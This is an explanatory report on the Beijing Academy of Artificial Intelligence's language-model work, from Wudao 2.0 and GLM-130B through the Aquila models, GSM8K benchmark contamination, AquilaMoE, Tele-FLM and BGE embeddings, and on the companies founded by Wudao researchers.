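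Ding and Xiao concluded that Wudao 2.0 was "overhyped" because it was a series of models rather than one versatile system, its scores were not always comparable with GPT-3's, and no paper described the largest model clearly enough for others to assess it. Connor Leahy, a founder of a group that builds open language models, also told Tang in the Eye on AI interview that people in the West had found it hard to get details.

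Yet in the same study, Ding and Xiao say that parameter counts can serve as a rough proxy for performance, and they cite BaGuaLu in support. They reason that models improve predictably as they grow, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. The proxy works for dense models trained on enough data, but it can be badly misleading for mixture-of-experts models such as M6-10T. Ding and Xiao themselves write that the race for size slowed after DeepMind found in 2022, with its Chinchilla model, that more training data may matter as much as more parameters.

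The record is easier to defend as engineering, whatever the quality of the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. In 2021 a trillion-parameter model required either Google's private system or a new one, and Tang's team built a new one, made most of it public and adapted it to a Chinese supercomputer with an unusual design. Mixture-of-experts models have since become common, so the team chose a productive line of research early.

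A collaboration of this size was also hard to supervise. In April 2022 BAAI admitted wrongdoing after readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a 200-page literature review with nearly 100 authors. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students, some with as little as a week to finish a section.

The team's next major language model was GLM-130B, which Tsinghua, BAAI and the start-up Zhipu released in August 2022. It is a dense model with 130 billion parameters, less than a thirteenth of Wudao 2.0's total. It used the blank-filling method from Wenhui, and outside researchers could apply to download it and run it on a single server. Tang also became more cautious in assessing the work. In a slide from *GLM*, a talk from about 2024, he wrote that the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed his side's research on large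 models was still a generation behind.

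## Staff, money and computing power since 2022

Tang Jie's team trained GLM-130B, the dense model that followed Wudao 2.0, on a company's computers. From then on, companies led the main language-model work of the people behind Wudao. By December 2026 one of these companies, Moonshot AI, had the best open-weight model available. BAAI's leaders present this shift as a success for the institute, but it can also be read as the loss of its best team. The best-known of these people had jobs elsewhere while they worked on Wudao, which qualifies both readings.

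### GLM-130B and the search for a sponsor

The idea for GLM-130B came from a brainstorming meeting in December 2021 at the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), Tang's laboratory at Tsinghua University. *GLM-130B* (2022), the group's paper on the project, describes the goal as an accurate dense model in Chinese and English that anyone could download and run on one server. But KEG found no organisation that would sponsor such a large project and let the group give the model away.

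Its first attempt, in January 2022, used a small donation of GPUs and ran into hardware failures, memory problems and unstable training. The group admitted that it had significantly underestimated how hard it was to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters. Around the same time, Tang told a podcast that a full run of a far larger Wudao model would be quite easy. By March the group was still short of machines, and it adapted its code to four different kinds of hardware in the hope of finding enough.

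Zhipu, a start-up that Tang had co-founded, offered its computers on 26 April. Training began on 6 May on 96 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. By 3 July the model had trained on 400 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to

6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 operations,

almost exactly GPT-3's training compute. GLM-130B answered 44.8 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, slightly better than GPT-3.

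Tsinghua KEG also reported that the largest Wudao 2.0 model was a 4.8-billion-parameter dense model extended with 480 experts, a detail missing from the launch. If each token went through one or two experts per layer, the model used roughly 5 to 8 billion parameters per token, far fewer than the 54 billion suggested by the 96-expert example. Training it on even 300 billion tokens would then have taken only 3 to 5 per cent of GPT-3's compute. GLM-130B was probably the first language model from this team to receive as much training as GPT-3.

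The credits list 31 people, 25 from three Tsinghua groups and six from Zhipu. BAAI appears once, as Tang's second affiliation, and Zhipu is the only computing sponsor named. A year earlier, BAAI had organised such work and supplied some of the computing power.

### Where the Wudao researchers went

According to a profile of the founders by Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, Tang, Zhang Peng and Liu Debing founded Zhipu in June 2019, about 16 months before work on Wudao began. All three came from KEG, where they had worked on AMiner, a search service for academic papers. These dates conflict with the common description of Zhipu as a product of Wudao. Tsinghua University, for example, wrote in an article on the project that Tang and his team had created the company to develop Wudao's uses further.

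Wudao influenced Zhipu's development. The company committed to large models after GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and took part in Wudao 2.0, then turned to smaller GLM models because Wudao 2.0 was slow and expensive to train. In late 2021 it returned to models with more than 100 billion parameters, and it bought used GPUs from game developers to save money. Tang was a Tsinghua professor throughout, including while he served as vice-dean at BAAI. He is now Zhipu's chief scientist.

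Yang Zhilin had an even looser connection. He studied in Tang's laboratory as an undergraduate, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and co-founded Recurrent AI, a start-up that raised nearly 100 million dollars. A Caixin profile of Yang (2026) places his part in Wudao and his work on Huawei's Pangu language model in this period. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) lists BAAI among his former affiliations but gives no post or dates.

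Yang co-authored the papers on GLM, FastMoE and P-tuning, three of the main methods behind Wudao. He left Recurrent AI, not the academy, to start Moonshot AI. Caixin dates the move to early 2023, and *Zhilin Yang*, an Innovators Under 35 award profile, dates the founding to April. Five of Recurrent AI's investors later began arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that Yang and a colleague had started raising money for Moonshot before obtaining the necessary waivers.

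Liu Zhiyuan and Zeng Guoyang came from Tsinghua's natural-language processing group. Both worked at OpenBMB, a laboratory that makes software for training and running large models, and Liu managed it. OpenBMB's *About Us* lists BAAI and Tsinghua as its founders and supporters. By 2024 OpenBMB listed its founders on the code-sharing site GitHub as the Tsinghua group and ModelBest, the company that Liu and Zeng had joined, and no longer mentioned BAAI. The change may reflect who was paying for the work by then, but it also left out BAAI's role in starting the project.

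According to Caixin's *ModelBest Begins Pre-IPO Tutoring as On-Device AI Competition Heats Up* (2026), ModelBest came out of the Tsinghua group and was formally established in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release. In June 2026, Liu was still a Tsinghua professor as well as ModelBest's chief scientist.

| Person | Main post during Wudao | Link to BAAI | Later company | Company founded |
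|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie | Professor, Tsinghua | Vice-dean | Zhipu | June 2019 |
| Yang Zhilin | Co-founder, Recurrent AI | Wudao contributor; post unclear | Moonshot AI | Early 2023 |
| Liu Zhiyuan | Tsinghua language group | Managed OpenBMB, which BAAI supported | ModelBest | August 2022 |
| Zeng Guoyang | Tsinghua language group | Member of OpenBMB | ModelBest | August 2022 |

Tang is the only one of the four with a clear senior role at BAAI, and his company is the only one that predates Wudao.

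### The companies in late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka (2026). On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale, Kimi scored 337 and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka found that the first publicly available closed model to reach Kimi's level, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier.

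The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model comes out. Raschka also cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so three months is a minimum.

Results on other tests were more mixed. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reported that Kimi was first among open models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they complete tasks for real users. Kimi scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

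Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, like the largest Wudao model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, only 1.6 times Wudao's total, but it uses about 104 billion of them for each token. That is at least 12 times as many as Wudao probably used.

Investors have responded to Moonshot's progress. In September, 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. It was raising money at a valuation of about 50 billion dollars, up from about 4.3 billion at the end of 2025. But its computing power was limited, and after releasing Kimi K3 in July it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could serve existing ones.

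Zhipu, also called Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Caixin described it as the world's first developer of large language models to go public. Its market value reached 1 trillion Hong Kong dollars (about 128 billion US dollars) on 22 June, after the release of GLM-5.2, which came second to Claude Fable 5 on a ranking for building web pages. By early September its value had fallen to about 66 billion US dollars, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan.

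ModelBest is smaller and instead makes models that run on phones and other devices, where a small model that works well is more useful than a large one. In August 2026 it began the supervised preparation that Chinese regulators require before a domestic listing. It could be the first language-model developer to use a special route on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies that are not yet profitable.

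### BAAI's people and money

BAAI had about 100 employees in 2023, probably not counting most of its part-time scholars. Its size alone would not prevent it from training a large language model, since GLM-130B had only 31 credited contributors. Keeping the researchers it needs is harder, because as a non-profit it cannot offer them anything comparable to Yang's stake in Moonshot. Caixin reports from company filings that he owns about 51.8 per cent of Moonshot's domestic company.

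Wang Zhongyuan was head of the institute by 14 June 2024, when he opened that year's BAAI Conference. Huang Tiejun, the founding dean, moved up to chairman, keeping the institute's most senior position. BAAI's stated purpose has changed little. Jiang (2024) noted in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* that several Wudao researchers were running prominent start-ups and that Premier Li Qiang had visited BAAI in March 2024.

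BAAI's current budget is hard to establish. The firmest figure is still the city science commission's 340 million yuan for 2018 and 2019. It covers only one funder and predates Wudao, so it cannot show whether BAAI's income rose or fell after 2022.

City funding for BAAI came to 170 million yuan a year, less than a fifth of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026. The two-year total was about $51 million. Moonshot raised more than $1.3 billion in 2024 and, according to China Money Network, over $2 billion in May 2026. BAAI's budget would need to have grown many times over since 2019 to be comparable.

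### What Jiuding could train

BAAI's own computing platform is called Jiuding. Reports from 2022 put its capacity at 1,000 petaflops, or 10^18 operations a second, with connections of 400 gigabits a second for each server. The platform supports several chip designs, and BAAI provides compilers, which translate code into instructions for each design.

At 40 per cent of its rated speed, a good result for a large run, Jiuding would perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would then take

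10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about eight years. The same calculation gives the time for smaller runs:

| Training run | Operations | Time on Jiuding at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B as trained | 3.1 × 10^23 | 9 days |
| GLM-130B on 4 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3 months |
| A model using 104 billion parameters per token, on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1 year |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 8 years |

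The third row uses Kimi K3.1 Pro's active parameter count and an assumed number of tokens, so it illustrates the scale of such a model and does not estimate Moonshot's actual training.

The threshold of 10^26 comes from a disclosure by Anthropic. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented a curve showing how well the company's models had predicted text over the years. At almost the same time, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reported his statement and added that many had used far less.

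backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. 10^26 operations is therefore an upper limit for most of Anthropic's models, but not necessarily for all of them. A model that needed a tenth as much would take Jiuding nine or ten months to train. That is possible in principle, but the model would probably be out of date by the time it was finished, and training it would leave no computing power for anything else. To complete 10^26 operations in three months, BAAI would need a platform about 32 times as large.

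The 40 per cent figure is also high. The 768 chips that trained GLM-130B had a combined rating of about 240 petaflops, and they averaged about a quarter of that over the 58 days of training. At the same rate, the longest run in the table would take 12 years. Jiuding's mixture of chips is a further problem, because training one model across different designs is difficult, and the platform's total rating is a poor guide to the largest group of chips that can work together.

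All this describes the platform as it was in 2022. BAAI may have expanded it since, although US export controls have limited which chips it can buy. The companies have expanded too. 晚点LatePost reported in August 2026 that Zhipu had put more than 50,000 new Chinese-made chips into use. Jiuding's 2022 rating is equivalent to about 3,200 A100s, the type of chip used to train GLM-130B. Chips differ in speed, but hardly by enough to close that gap.

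In 2022 the reported capacity of BAAI's Jiuding platform was about four times that of the machines Zhipu lent to the GLM-130B team, enough to repeat the model's training in nine days. That summer, Tsinghua KEG wrote that it wanted to train the model on ten times as much text and was looking for sponsors. At its reported capacity, Jiuding could have done this in three months. The team was led by BAAI's own vice-dean but was asking for computing power elsewhere, perhaps because Jiuding was not ready, its chips were unsuitable, or other projects had already claimed the time.

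### A lost team or a successful incubator

The argument that BAAI lost its frontier team starts with this period. In 2021 it had brought Tsinghua's language and computing groups, other universities and companies into one project, and had access to a leading supercomputer. Two years later the same people were competing through separate, privately funded companies with their own machines. BAAI was left with about 100 people and a platform that was falling behind.

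This account has a weakness, because BAAI never had the team as a company has employees. It had borrowed Tang and Liu, who were Tsinghua professors, and Yang, who was running a start-up. BAAI lost its position as the organisation they needed for large-scale work as soon as investors would pay for that work. GLM-130B suggests that the change had begun before ChatGPT, when Zhipu supplied the computers that the group could not get from anyone else.

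On the other account, BAAI did its job. 新京报 argued this in its June 2026 report on BAAI as a training ground for China's AI founders. That November, it adapted a Chinese saying for the headline of its interview with Wang, which was that success need not be one's own and that BAAI has friends everywhere. There is good evidence for the friends, because people who left BAAI keep coming back to its conference, which they would be unlikely to do if they had left on bad terms. *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026), a history of the conference by 每日经济新闻, describes how the founders and technical heads of Moonshot, Zhipu, ModelBest and other companies dominated the 2024 meeting. Yang drew such crowds that he needed staff to help him leave. Liu was on the opening panel in 2026.

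The state may not care much which organisation gets the credit. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, counted Moonshot's Kimi K3 as part of the "China team". If the city and the ministry set up BAAI to strengthen Beijing's AI industry, three large-model companies with roots in its first big project look like a good return on a few hundred million yuan.

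How much of that return BAAI can claim depends on what would have happened without it, and Tsinghua has a stronger claim than BAAI to all three companies. Zhipu already existed, and ModelBest grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. Yang had trained at Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon and Google and had already founded one company. According to Caixin, he started the second because ChatGPT convinced him that the time was right. Caixin names venture funds and technology firms as investors in his two companies, but not BAAI.

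China would evidently have had strong open models without BAAI. DeepSeek developed within a Chinese hedge fund, outside the Wudao project, and by September 2026 it was valued at about 74 billion dollars, more than Moonshot or Zhipu.

But it might have had fewer, or had them later. In 2020 and 2021 few Chinese organisations were prepared to let academics try to train models of this size. Wudao let them try, and make expensive mistakes, with someone else's money. Zhipu learned that a giant mixture-of-experts model cost too much to train, and changed course before it had customers. Yang worked on FastMoE two years before he founded a company whose best models use the same mixture-of-experts design. BAAI paid for an early joint project, and the participants took what they learned to companies they had founded or would soon found. "Incubator" is too strong a word for this role, because it implies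 that the companies began at BAAI.

Which of the two accounts is right makes little difference to BAAI's own capacity, because in both, the people with the most experience of training large language models now work mainly for companies that can outspend it.

### Huang Tiejun's account of BAAI's task

In a May 2025 interview, summarised in Peking University's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), Huang called the incubation of AI companies a by-product. He said BAAI's task was "0-to-1" innovation, meaning the first version of something new, and "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". He wanted BAAI to be the first stop for AI talent in Beijing and to become one of the best AI institutions in the world. He also said that science depends on the inspiration of genius, while technology depends more on material resources and repeated trial and error.

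This role makes sense for a public institute, because university groups rarely have the engineers or machines for a large project and companies have to justify the expense to their investors. A year later Huang applied the same reasoning to robots. In 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he said companies were right to use mature technology for well-defined problems, while a research institute should pursue robots that could cope with any situation.

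The history of large language models fits Huang's description less well. GLM and FastMoE contained new ideas, but Wudao as a whole followed an approach that an American company had pioneered. Huang said in 2025 that nobody would recognise Beijing as an international centre of innovation if it just did what others had done. By that standard, Wudao, BAAI's most famous project, was mostly an effort to catch up.

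Companies soon overcame their reluctance to train very large models, and Huawei and Alibaba were doing so in 2021. In 2022 a university group conceived GLM-130B and a start-up provided the machines, with BAAI in a background role. Universities supposedly could not do such work and companies supposedly would not, but here they did it together. Moonshot has since released the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model for free while preparing to sell shares to the public. Some work does fall between what universities can do and what companies will do, but it changes quickly, and BAAI has to leave a field about as soon as the field proves important.

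Huang's distinction between science and technology raises another difficulty, because many discoveries in this field have come from trial and error on a very large scale. Nobody could have learned how GPT-3 would behave without paying to train it. An institute that leaves the expensive work to companies may therefore leave them the discoveries as well. Huang could reply that the next important idea may be cheap to test, and that a small institute can risk being wrong more often than a company with shareholders. That would be a good reason for BAAI to stop competing on language models altogether, but it did not stop at once, and in 2023 it began releasing a new family of them called Aquila.

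## The Aquila language models, 2023–2024

On 26 March 2022, a year before Aquila, BAAI published *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), a long survey of the whole field of large models. The survey, for which BAAI admitted plagiarism that April, covered 16 topics, from training data and computing systems to translation and protein research. Jack Clark, writing in his newsletter Import AI (2022) on 5 April, read it as a statement of intent of the kind a large private lab such as Microsoft or Google might make. Because BAAI had close ties to the government and the universities, Clark expected any large models from the project to spread more evenly through China's AI industry than a private company's would.

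Three days later, Nicholas Carlini (2022), in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research*, showed that the survey had copied from his own paper on duplicated text in training data and at least a dozen others. After one of his co-authors noticed familiar sentences in the survey, Carlini used their duplicate-finding software to compare it with almost every paper accepted at the leading conferences. To exclude stock phrases, he kept only passages of ten words or more that appeared in the survey and in exactly one earlier paper. One copied passage still included "we show", as if the result were the survey's own, and was missing a percentage sign.

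Carlini's collection left out papers that no conference had accepted, so he may have missed some copying. He also wrote that about 1 per cent of accepted papers contain a larger share of copied text than the survey did, and he asked readers not to start a witch hunt. Sha Yuan, the first author of the paper on BAAI's WuDaoCorpora text collection, withdrew the survey on 20 April. The last version with any text dates from 2 April, and no corrected version followed.

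### Aquila and Aquila2

BAAI returned to language models in June 2023 with Wudao 3.0, a collection of open models. The collection's language models, called Aquila, worked in Chinese and English, and BAAI announced versions with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. A second generation, Aquila2, followed in October with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, and an experimental 70-billion-parameter version came out in November. All the Aquila2 models are dense.

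*Aquila2 Technical Report* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) describes how BAAI trained the second generation of Aquila models. BAAI was now training language models with its own staff. All nine of the report's authors belonged to one BAAI team, whereas GLM-130B had been credited to Tsinghua and Zhipu.

The training text came from Chinese and English web pages, encyclopedias, books, scientific papers, code and question-and-answer forums. The team took only a few thousand trusted sources from WuDaoCorpora, then removed about 3 per cent of that text as risky, for example because it contained private data or advertising. BAAI released the weights under its own licence agreement. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, lists the 70-billion-parameter chat model's weights and training code as available and its main data sources as thoroughly documented. It found no list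 of the data BAAI used to turn the model into a chatbot.

The team changed the mix of text as training went on. The 34-billion-parameter model, Aquila2-34B, went through three phases:

1. 523 billion tokens, mostly of web text, to learn the two languages.
2. 1,053 billion tokens with less web text and more textbooks, papers and reference material.
3. 298 billion tokens that also included question-and-answer pairs and academic datasets made for particular tasks.

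The team tracked the loss, the scores on standard tests and how fast the parameters were changing. When the loss levelled off, it brought in new data, and the loss fell again. Zhang and colleagues present these falls as evidence that the method works, though the loss also falls if the new text is easier to predict. They accept this explanation for one sharp drop while training the 34-billion-parameter model, which brought no immediate gain on the tests.

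The three phases add up to 1,874 billion tokens, so the training compute of Aquila2-34B was about

6 × 34 billion × 1,874 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10^23 operations,

roughly a fifth more than GPT-3's. BAAI used 512 Nvidia A100 chips, each of which processed about 666 tokens a second. At that speed the run would take 64 days without interruptions, and the chips would be working at about 44 per cent of their rated speed. The GLM-130B team had managed about a quarter. By this measure BAAI's engineers were good at the job, but the job was about the size of one that OpenAI had finished three years earlier.

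### Training on mixed chips

BAAI trained the 70-billion-parameter model on a cluster that combined A100 chips with A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The chips in a large run have to synchronize at every step, so if each gets the same amount of work, the faster ones sit idle until the slower ones finish.

FlagScale, BAAI's training software, can divide work unevenly between weaker and stronger chips in two ways. It can split the model by layers. A 23-layer model might run as a chain of five stages, with four layers in each of two stages on the weaker chips and five in each of three stages on the stronger chips. Or it can keep several complete copies of the model and vary how many examples each one handles. Two copies on weaker chips might each take one example at a time while three copies on stronger chips each take two, for a total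 of eight examples per round.

The A100 and A800 are nearly the same chip, so they were an easy test of the method. In April 2024 BAAI announced that it had also trained the 70-billion-parameter model on a mixture of chips from Nvidia and the Chinese company Iluvatar. That would be a much harder test, but the announcement included neither the number of tokens nor any scores.

The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1,269 billion tokens, about a third fewer than Aquila2-34B. Zhang and colleagues write that budget constraints kept the larger model from getting enough tokens in the first two phases.

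### Scores against Llama 2 and Qwen

Zhang and colleagues compared Aquila2 with open models released before December 2023, including Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen. The scores below are historical, and none of these models is near the frontier today. The compute figures are estimates based on the usual rule of thumb.

| | Aquila2-34B | Aquila2-70B | Qwen-14B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
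| Training compute (operations) | 3.8 × 10^23 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Mean, all tests | 72.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 68.0 |
| Mean, English tests | 68.6 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| Mean, Chinese tests | 76.6 | 69.1 | 72.2 | 69.3 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 73.7 | 53.9 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 39.0 | 35.4 | 32.3 | 29.9 |

On these figures Aquila2-34B beat a model twice its size that had more than twice its training compute. (Zhang and colleagues give its mean as 68.09 in their text, but the 20 individual scores they list do average 72.2.)

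The lead looks less secure when broken down by test. Nearly half of the advantage over Qwen-14B comes from two Chinese tests. In one, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other, it judges whether a set of keywords fits a scientific abstract. Aquila2's last training phase included academic datasets made for particular tasks, so the model may have been trained on similar questions.

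The 70-billion-parameter model had a consistently lower training loss than the 34-billion-parameter model, yet it scored 20 points lower on MMLU. It was trained on less of the knowledge-heavy text, and the team gave it a different dataset in the last phase of training. Apparently the choice of late training data affected these scores more than the doubling in model size did.

*Skywork* (2023), a paper on a competing Chinese model, shows how strong this effect can be. The Skywork team gave a half-trained model another 1 billion tokens of text resembling the tests. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 6.9 to 40.7 per cent, and its score on a Chinese exam test rose from 28.3 to 50.8. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text. Training of this kind makes scores a poor guide to how a model will do on anything else, though it isn't cheating, since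 people also learn from practice questions.

The same team measured how well 13 models predicted recent Chinese articles and posts, which are much harder to prepare for. Aquila2-34B was the largest of the 13 and came eleventh, behind Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model. It beat only the early Chinese model MOSS and a Llama 2 model trained mostly on English. The Skywork team chose the texts and its own model came first, so the exact order deserves some caution. Still, eleventh place is hard to reconcile with BAAI's own comparison, in which Aquila2-34B had the best average.

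### The GSM8K contamination

The Skywork team also found the first public sign that Aquila2-34B's training data included test questions, a problem called benchmark contamination. The GSM8K benchmark has separate training and test problems. The team had GPT-4 write new problems in the same style and measured each model's loss, or how poorly it predicted the text, on all three sets. The losses should be about equal for a model that was trained on none of the problems.

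For 13 of the 14 models, the loss on the test problems was within 0.11 of the loss on the new ones. For Aquila2-34B the gap was 0.51, with a loss of 0.78 on the test problems and 1.29 on the new ones. This means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 46 per cent in the test problems and about 28 per cent in the new ones, which it could not have seen. The Skywork team called the result an anomaly that deserved further study.

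The Skywork result came in October 2023. On 16 November BAAI added a note, *Update README.md*, to the model's download page, saying it had found GSM8K test data in the training set. BAAI did not mention Skywork, and it is unclear whether the Skywork result prompted the search. It traced the problem to "mathematical dataset A", a collection of more than 2 million examples recommended by a team it had often worked with. The collection included all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. Routine checks for duplicates and quality had not caught them because nobody had searched for test questions.

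BAAI removed the GSM8K score and did not replace it with a corrected one. In the August 2024 technical report, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to disregard the GSM8K results. They point to a re-evaluation on other tests, such as translation and working out what a pronoun refers to, neither of which measures arithmetic.

Outside results don't give a reliable measure of Aquila2-34B's ability. A public leaderboard gave the model 0.61 per cent on GSM8K. In *Inquiry Regarding Accuracy Calculation for GSM8K Metric*, the user qwerwxy went through the recorded answers and counted 56.25 per cent as correct. The leaderboard's staff replied that the test requires answers in a particular format and penalises models that do not use it. Even the higher figure is unreliable, because the model had already been trained on the problems.

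The extent of the contamination beyond GSM8K is less certain. In the November note, BAAI said it was checking all 2 trillion tokens and had so far found no questions from MMLU or its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. A later version of the note, in BAAI's *AquilaChat2 34B*, lists 21 tests that BAAI had searched the data for, but does not give the results.

Many developers had trained on GSM8K's practice problems. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT reword benchmark questions and checked whether 31 models predicted the original wording better than the new one. They concluded that about half of the models might have trained on the practice sets of maths benchmarks. In the Skywork test, Qwen-14B showed a stronger sign of training on the practice problems than Aquila2-34B did. Aquila2 stood out because its training data also included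 the test set. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that has seen both sets can get the same result as one that has seen neither, so their method could easily miss a case like Aquila2's.

BAAI's disclosure was better than most. It came about a month after the model's release and included the cause and the number of questions. But BAAI did not name the dataset or the team that had recommended it, so other developers who had used the dataset could not tell that they had a problem.

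### AquilaMoE: growing a large model from a small one

BAAI tried to save computation on its next model by starting each larger version from the parameters of the smaller one. In *AquilaMoE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, enlarged it to 16 billion parameters, and then turned that into a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts.

A model can become wider without changing its output. Suppose a layer multiplies an input *x* by a weight of 0.6. The wider layer receives *x* twice and gives each copy a weight of 0.3, so the result is still 0.6*x*. But two identical weights with identical inputs also get identical corrections, so they stay equal throughout training and the larger model cannot learn more than the original.

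The team filled some of the new positions with weights from the next layer up, since neighbouring layers do similar work. To make the model deeper, the team spread copies of layers through the network instead of stacking a second copy of the whole model on top.

It tested these ideas by enlarging a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which had a loss of 2.97, to 7 billion parameters. The larger model started at a loss of 12.22 with random weights, 7.81 with weights borrowed from the next layer, and 3.31 with plain copying. Despite its worse start, the model with borrowed weights overtook the plainly copied one after some further training.

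In the last stage, the team copied the feed-forward network in each layer of the 16-billion-parameter model eight times to make the experts and added an untrained gate. The experts started out identical and diverged as the gate sent them different tokens. A penalty during training kept the gate from sending too many tokens to a few experts, a safeguard the first version of FastMoE lacked. Each token goes to two experts and uses about 30 billion parameters.

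| Stage | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 7 billion | 3,600 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Larger dense model | 16 billion | 1,200 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 30 billion | 545 billion | 1.0 × 10^23 |

The total is about 3.6 × 10^23 operations, slightly less than for Aquila2-34B. Zhang and colleagues calculate that their method took 52 days instead of 214 and used less than a third of the computing power. The 214 days are for a hypothetical run that would train the full-sized model on all 5,345 billion tokens. The resulting model might well have been better, because its training would have used much more computation. The figures therefore show that the method saves time and computing power, but not that it produces a model of the same quality.

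The team used one type of chip for the first stage and a slower type for the other two, but did not name either. Seven of the authors worked for MetaX, a Chinese chip-maker, so the slower chips may have been the company's own.

AquilaMoE scored 61 per cent on MMLU, up from 57 for the 16-billion-parameter model and 46 for the 7-billion one. Its GSM8K score was 54.5 per cent, almost double the 16-billion model's, but its score for writing short programs fell from 30 to 16. Zhang and colleagues compared it only with its two predecessors. Its MMLU score was well below those BAAI had reported for Llama 2 70B (69.5) and Aquila2-34B (73.7). Different test methods may explain part of the gap. But AquilaMoE was newer than Aquila2-34B and used about the same training compute, so its 13-point lower score is another reason to doubt that the older model's result reflected general ability.

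### Tele-FLM, and the end of the line

BAAI's largest well-documented training run was a joint project with the state-owned operator China Telecom. *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (Li, Yao et al., 2024) describes a dense model with 52 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, about two-thirds of them English. Nine of the report's 20 authors worked at BAAI, including four of the six joint lead authors, and the model continued an earlier BAAI series called FLM.

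To avoid failed runs, which can cost more than the successful one, the team first built a small model with the same 64 layers but a sixteenth of the width, for a total of 283 million parameters. It used this model to test settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters, and then applied a mathematical rule to convert the best settings to the full width. The team then trained the full model in a single run of about two months on 896 A800 chips, interrupted only by hardware failures.

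Li and colleagues report results comparable to those of Llama 2 70B in English and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model in Chinese. They write that they removed the test sets of common benchmarks from their training data and avoided any "benchmark-oriented trick". The report came out five months after BAAI's note about GSM8K.

Training Tele-FLM took 6.3 × 10^23 operations, about twice as many as GLM-130B in 2022. Meta had meanwhile trained Llama 3 on at least 49,152 chips of a newer type, according to Li and colleagues. At its rated capacity, BAAI's own Jiuding platform could have completed the Tele-FLM run in less than three weeks, so that capacity does not explain why these models were small.

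The follow-up paper *52B to 1T* (2024) extended the series to 1 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size on 2 trillion tokens would take the same 896 chips more than three years if it used all its parameters for every token. The trillion-parameter model was therefore a demonstration of the method, much like the largest Wudao models.

BAAI is not known to have trained another general language model on this scale from scratch since 2024. It seems to have stopped gradually. In August 2024 the AquilaMoE team still named larger mixture-of-experts models as future work. BAAI's leaders later said they made the change because BAAI's role was to do work that companies would not. However, the team that trained the 70-billion-parameter Aquila2 had said it fell short because it lacked the budget.

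## Open tools for search, testing and Chinese chips

BAAI's most downloaded models are small *embedding models*, which cannot hold a conversation but help computers find texts with similar meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the computer compares the lists. BAAI released its BGE (BAAI General Embedding) family of these models in August 2023, two months after the first Aquila models. The largest of the first BGE models had 326 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Aquila2-34B, so BAAI's limited budget mattered much less. BAAI has also released software for running models on Chinese chips and tests for other developers' models, but there is less evidence of how many people use them.

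### How BGE learns to match texts

A typical use of an embedding model is in a chatbot that answers questions about a company's documents. The software splits the documents into passages, and the embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers. When someone asks a question, the model converts that too. The software then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. If the embedding model picks the wrong passages, even a very good language model will answer badly.

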